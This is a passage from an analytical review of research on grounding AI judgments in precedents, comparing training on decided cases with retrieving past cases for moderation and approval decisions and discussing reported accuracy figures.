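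This result does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that better reasoning improves conduct, because the experiments tested different things. Kutasov and colleagues trained on answers that worked through each dilemma in detail, while Khursheed and colleagues mainly changed the justification given for a fixed set of rules. National advantage is also an odd reason to avoid harm, and it would not apply where harm helped America. A constitution that explained what harm does to its victims might have produced a different result. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect.

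Khursheed and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them. But they also cite experiments in which later training on general skills weakened the effects of earlier training on ethical documents, and one in which a small amount of conflicting data erased those effects. Developers who train a model on decided cases would therefore have to test it again after all its other training.

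### What carries over to decided cases

None of these experiments trained a model on adjudicated cases, in which a board hears both sides of a dispute and is held to its earlier decisions. Claude wrote Anthropic's dilemmas and answers, and rewrote the advice to fit a constitution the company had chosen. Another model revised the answers about harassment and illegal acts to fit constitutions the researchers had written. The requests in the other experiments came mostly from existing datasets of harmful and harmless prompts.

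Correct outcomes can teach a model surprisingly little, and this is probably the finding that carries over best. Ten thousand examples of an AI doing the right thing reduced misconduct by only seven percentage points, even though they closely resembled the test. Labels such as "justified" and "not justified" contain less information than those examples. This is a good argument for using the reasons in a precedent corpus if a developer has access to them.

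It is less clear that courts' own reasons would work. Anthropic's advice had almost no effect until Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution, and judges do not write opinions to improve an AI's character. Many opinions are mostly about procedure, and some justify a result that the judge reached on other grounds. A developer could have a model rewrite the opinions, but the model would need a standard to follow. If that standard were the developer's constitution, the rewritten opinions might reflect the constitution more than the court's reasoning.

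A model could turn the pharmacists' board's decision about the bus driver into a conversation in which the pharmacist asks for advice before she phones his employer. The reply would discuss the danger, the need to speak to him first and how little she should reveal, without mentioning a ruling. Experts could check that the reply gave only the board's reasons. This would preserve more of the decision than rewriting it to fit a general constitution, and would use the form of training that worked best for Anthropic.

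One advantage of precedent corpora is that they contain both conduct a board approved and conduct it condemned, often with similar facts, whereas the 500 requests in the experiment with cases all called for refusal. But they also contain dissents, overruled decisions and judges who reach the same decision for different reasons. Claude rewrote all of Anthropic's advice to fit a single document, so the results do not show what a model would learn from conflicting reasons.

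An experiment could test how much the decisions contribute and how much rewriting them as advice contributes. Researchers would train four copies of one model, one on a board's outcomes, one on its original opinions, one on advice based on those opinions, and one on advice about the same situations based only on a constitution. They would then test each copy's verdicts in another profession and its conduct as an agent. If advice based on the board's opinions worked no better than advice based on the constitution, the decisions would have added only realistic situations to the training data.

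## Looking up precedents at decision time instead of training on them

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and show it past cases when it makes a decision. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tests this on online moderation, where a community's real standards often go beyond its written rules. The method gives a person or a language model past decisions on similar cases instead of the rules.

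### From similar cases to a verdict

Software first turns every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the 15 past comments closest to the new one. A person or model reviews each one alongside its verdict and marks it as a precedent or as not applicable. The system adopts the most common verdict among the precedents, using the closest case to break a tie. Marking a case as not applicable is a kind of distinguishing, but nobody has to name the difference that justifies it.

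One comment in Chen and Zhang's annotation tool invites readers to join a chat server for a game on Roblox. Suppose the software retrieves six invitations to other chat servers, five of which moderators removed, and nine ordinary comments about Roblox, all of which they kept. A participant who marks only the invitations as precedents gets a vote of five to one for removal. Counting all 15 cases would have given a vote of ten to five for keeping the comment. The participant's judgment of relevance therefore decides the outcome, but the system records that judgment only as six marks.

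### Written rules against 15 cases

Chen and Zhang used comments from three Reddit communities and treated the moderators' decisions as the correct answers. One community was "Am I the Asshole?", where the question was whether the moderators had kept a comment, not who was at fault in the story. Two other groups rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Members of both groups had seen toxic posts, and members of one had also been targets of them. For each group, the correct answer was its average rating, rounded.

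The researchers recruited 95 people and compared those who used written guidelines with those who used retrieved cases. They ran the same comparison on GPT-4 Turbo. These are the gains in accuracy from using cases, in percentage points:

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
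| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| "Am I the Asshole?" | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suggest that moderators of "Am I the Asshole?" are unusually lenient, even towards stories that may be invented, so there is less for precedents to clarify.

The gains are large, but some of the tests on people were very small. Each participant judged ten items, and the Coronavirus result comes from a single set of ten comments. If three people judged each set, as planned, a gain of 23.3 points is seven more correct verdicts out of 30. Part of the gain on toxicity may come from learning how a group uses the rating scale. Rated examples show whether the group gives a mild insult a 2 or a 3, which a list of the signs of a toxic post does not.

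### Why the precedents had to bind

After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the count. In the four groups where counted verdicts were significantly more accurate than rule-based ones, participants' own verdicts showed no such significant advantage, so seeing relevant examples was apparently not enough. People may have recognised a similar case and still followed their own taste. For example, someone could accept that the moderators had removed invitations just like this one and still keep it because it looks harmless. Counting the marks prevents this, which helps if the aim is to reproduce the community's decisions.

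The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the published tests compare each kind of verdict only with the rules, not with the other kind. The pattern was also reversed on "Am I the Asshole?", where free verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points and counted verdicts were not significantly better. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo, which judged each past comment in a separate prompt.

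A "binding" precedent also constrains the decision less here than in law. The method defines a precedent as a case that supports a similar decision, and the person or model marking a case can see its verdict. Someone who already wants to remove a comment can therefore mark cases where comments were removed as precedents.

### Agreement without reasons

A majority vote among all the retrieved cases requires no judgment about relevance after the search. Chen and Zhang plotted the accuracy of such a vote beside that of their own method, but they reported no test of whether marking precedents improved on the vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the search.

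*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a later system built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that relies on the search and a vote alone. A model extracts a post's main claim, topic, type of expression and most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000 and takes a vote among those similar enough to the new post. The library also stores the reasons for each decision, but they don't affect the vote. In a test on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk, CaseLaw identified 83.9% of the posts correctly, averaged over the four levels.

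Similarity matching can therefore reproduce most of a platform's decisions, at least within one subject. Its accuracy still depends on what the system compares. In a simpler test on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, comparing the raw posts identified 68.8% of the safe ones and 64.6% of the unsafe ones. Comparing the extracted fields raised these figures to 88.0% and 85.2%. The people who chose the fields had decided what counted as relevant, much as HYPO's programmers did in choosing its dimensions.

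*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gives further evidence of matching. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability without writing text. The models had to decide whether a sentence broke Facebook's hate-speech policy and, if so, which of 41 categories it fell under. Jev was right 29.4% of the time when given only the written policy, 51.6% when also given five similar past cases, and 52.5% when given only the past cases, with meaningless codes in place of the category names.

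This last version was easier in one way, because Jev had to choose only among the codes of the retrieved cases. Even so, a model without the policy or the category names did as well as one with both. It may have worked out what the examples had in common, but copying the code of the most similar example could have produced the same score. The benefit of precedents also varies by model. In the main test on Reddit communities' own rules, adding cases raised Jev's accuracy by about five points and Laya's by only about one.

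### What a language model does with the cases it reads

Many systems place retrieved cases in a language model's prompt and let the model decide freely. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a case's facts from that of its verdict. They wrote 65 requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under nine public policies. All were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model received each request with its policy and three nearly identical past cases.

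One Airbnb guest requested a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. When shown three weaker past claims marked "deny", it approved none. When the researchers changed the labels to "approve", it approved all six. The quoted explanation for one of these approvals cites the policy's rule on amenities but does not mention the past cases. Across all the requests, changing the labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 21.8 points.

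Four of the seven models followed the labels in this way. The largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. When the researchers removed the labels, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the past cases were strong claims than when they were weak ones. DeepSeek usually did the same. When the past cases involved guests who had no hot water at all, it described ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

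The models may have been distinguishing the cases by noticing what the request lacked compared with a strong claim, or they may have shown a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak beside an extreme one. Yao and colleagues could not tell which. Neither is a good use of precedent if the missing feature does not matter under the policy. In the result model of precedent, the success of a stronger claim does not decide whether a weaker one succeeds, and it is no reason to reject the weaker one.

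GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human reviewers in 94.9% of decisions when it had only the policy, and even correctly labeled retrieved cases lowered its agreement by 15.4 points. The requests were deliberately borderline and the researchers wrote the past cases themselves, so real records might lower agreement less. But the result suggests that the gains Chen and Zhang found over written rules may not carry over to current models when the rules are reasonably complete.

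### Building a case repository

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no verdict attached, unlike the comments that moderators remove. Feng and colleagues designed their case repository to supply these missing verdicts. Each case is a request to an AI system, and the verdict concerns how the system should respond.

For legal advice, they started with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the mobile-game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The 20 legal experts considered five types of response: a warning that the request breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types were appropriate and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these facts included where it operates, whether children play its games and what kind of data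 it collects.

After GPT-4 varies the cases along these dimensions, members of the public rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit variations that make no sense.

A finished entry contains a request and people's ratings, but not their reasons. The experts' reasons are reflected only in the choice of dimensions. If the public prefers a follow-up question for the game company, the entry does not show whether people were worried about children's data or just found the request vague. Asking raters which fact mattered most would recover some of their reasons. When Caputo described the project, the team had not yet used the repository to align a model, so its effect on a model's behaviour was unknown.

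### Retrieval compared with training

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) used the same precedents for retrieval and for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked somewhat better than retrieval, and combining them worked best. The vision model LLaVA judged whether images broke any of 11 content policies, with only 16 example images per policy. Its F1 score was 0.552 with the policies in its prompt, 0.613 with retrieved precedents, 0.653 after fine-tuning on the precedents' captions and verdicts, and 0.688 with both fine-tuning and retrieval.

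The retrieved precedents included reasons, and leaving them out lowered the score by only about two points. This is weak evidence against the value of reasons, because a model wrote them and they may have repeated what was already obvious from the image.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when the policy changes. Lu and colleagues introduced exemptions, for example for factual posts about one individual, which changed the correct label of a fifth of their posts. These are the shares of posts that each system identified correctly, averaged over the four risk levels:

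| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples with old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned classifier with retrieved examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw with updated labels | 83.9% | 82.8% |

If the fine-tuned model had kept giving its old answers, it would have scored roughly 61%, plus any old mistakes that the new policy happened to make correct. Its actual score is close to that, so Lu and colleagues probably did not retrain it on the new labels. The table therefore shows how badly an outdated model performs, but it does not compare retrieval with retraining. However, *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) estimates that retraining a model after a policy change typically takes weeks, including the time to collect and label data.

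Updating a library is quicker than retraining a model, but it still takes work. An editor could mark *Booth v. Maryland* as overruled in a few minutes, but later decisions that relied on *Booth* would remain in the library as precedents until someone found them too. At Xiaohongshu, moderators search for affected cases by similarity and by keyword, then check them individually. Missed cases can greatly affect a model's decisions. When Yao and colleagues reversed every verdict in a searchable store of cases, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong verdicts. Editing the library also doesn't change the model's weights, so a language model that learned *Booth* in pretraining might still follow it.

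Retrieval is easier to audit than training if the retrieved cases decide the verdict by vote. Anyone can then see which cases counted and argue that one was irrelevant or wrong. With a trained model, researchers can usually only estimate how much each training case influenced the verdict, as Valvoda and Cotterell did for the European Court. But when a language model reads the retrieved cases and decides freely, a list of those cases shows only what was in the prompt. In the hot-water dispute, DeepSeek's explanation did not show that the labels had changed its verdict.

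Training takes a lot of work at the start, while retrieval adds work to every decision. Chen and Zhang's method needs 15 prompts for each comment, compared with one for written rules. CaseLaw avoids the extra prompts by voting, but Lu and colleagues first had to train its extraction model on 100,000 annotated posts.

The library also has to be large, varied and balanced. CaseLaw's average F1 score was 64.0 out of 100 with 1,000 cases and 83.8 with 40,000. It fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had near duplicates. Court records would need a lot of editing to meet these conditions, since some outcomes are much more common than others and many judgments repeat the same dispute.

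### When no similar case exists

A trained model will usually answer a question whether or not its training cases cover it. A retrieval system can detect that no case in its library is close to the question, but only some systems act on this. CaseLaw sends a post to a human reviewer if no past case is similar enough to count toward the decision. Case law grounding adopts the verdict of the closest case even if the person or model has marked every retrieved case as not applicable. Feng and colleagues would add the new request to the repository, so that people could judge it and later requests would have a precedent.

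A few examples of a new kind of case can help a model a lot. Yang and colleagues trained models on ten policies and then introduced an eleventh with 16 example images. Their combination of fine-tuning and retrieval had an F1 score of 0.659 on the new policy, compared with 0.492 for a model fine-tuned on fixed policies. Because the new policy came with examples, this result doesn't show whether a model can apply old reasons to a situation with none.

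Searching by similarity may work poorly for that harder task. Suppose the accountant whose client skipped a crane's safety inspections asks for guidance, and the software searches the pharmacists' board's decisions. It might return disputes about invoices and miss the case of the school bus driver, which raises the same considerations in different words. A model could reject the invoice disputes as irrelevant, but it could not follow a precedent the search didn't find.

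One alternative is to search for shared factors. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), a language model looks for factors in past cases in light of the new case, and a formal method of argumentation uses them to reach a decision. On artificial credit card applications, the method did better than the baseline only when the new application had many factors. In the accountant's case, the model would still have to recognise that an uninspected crane and a driver with seizures pose the same kind of danger.
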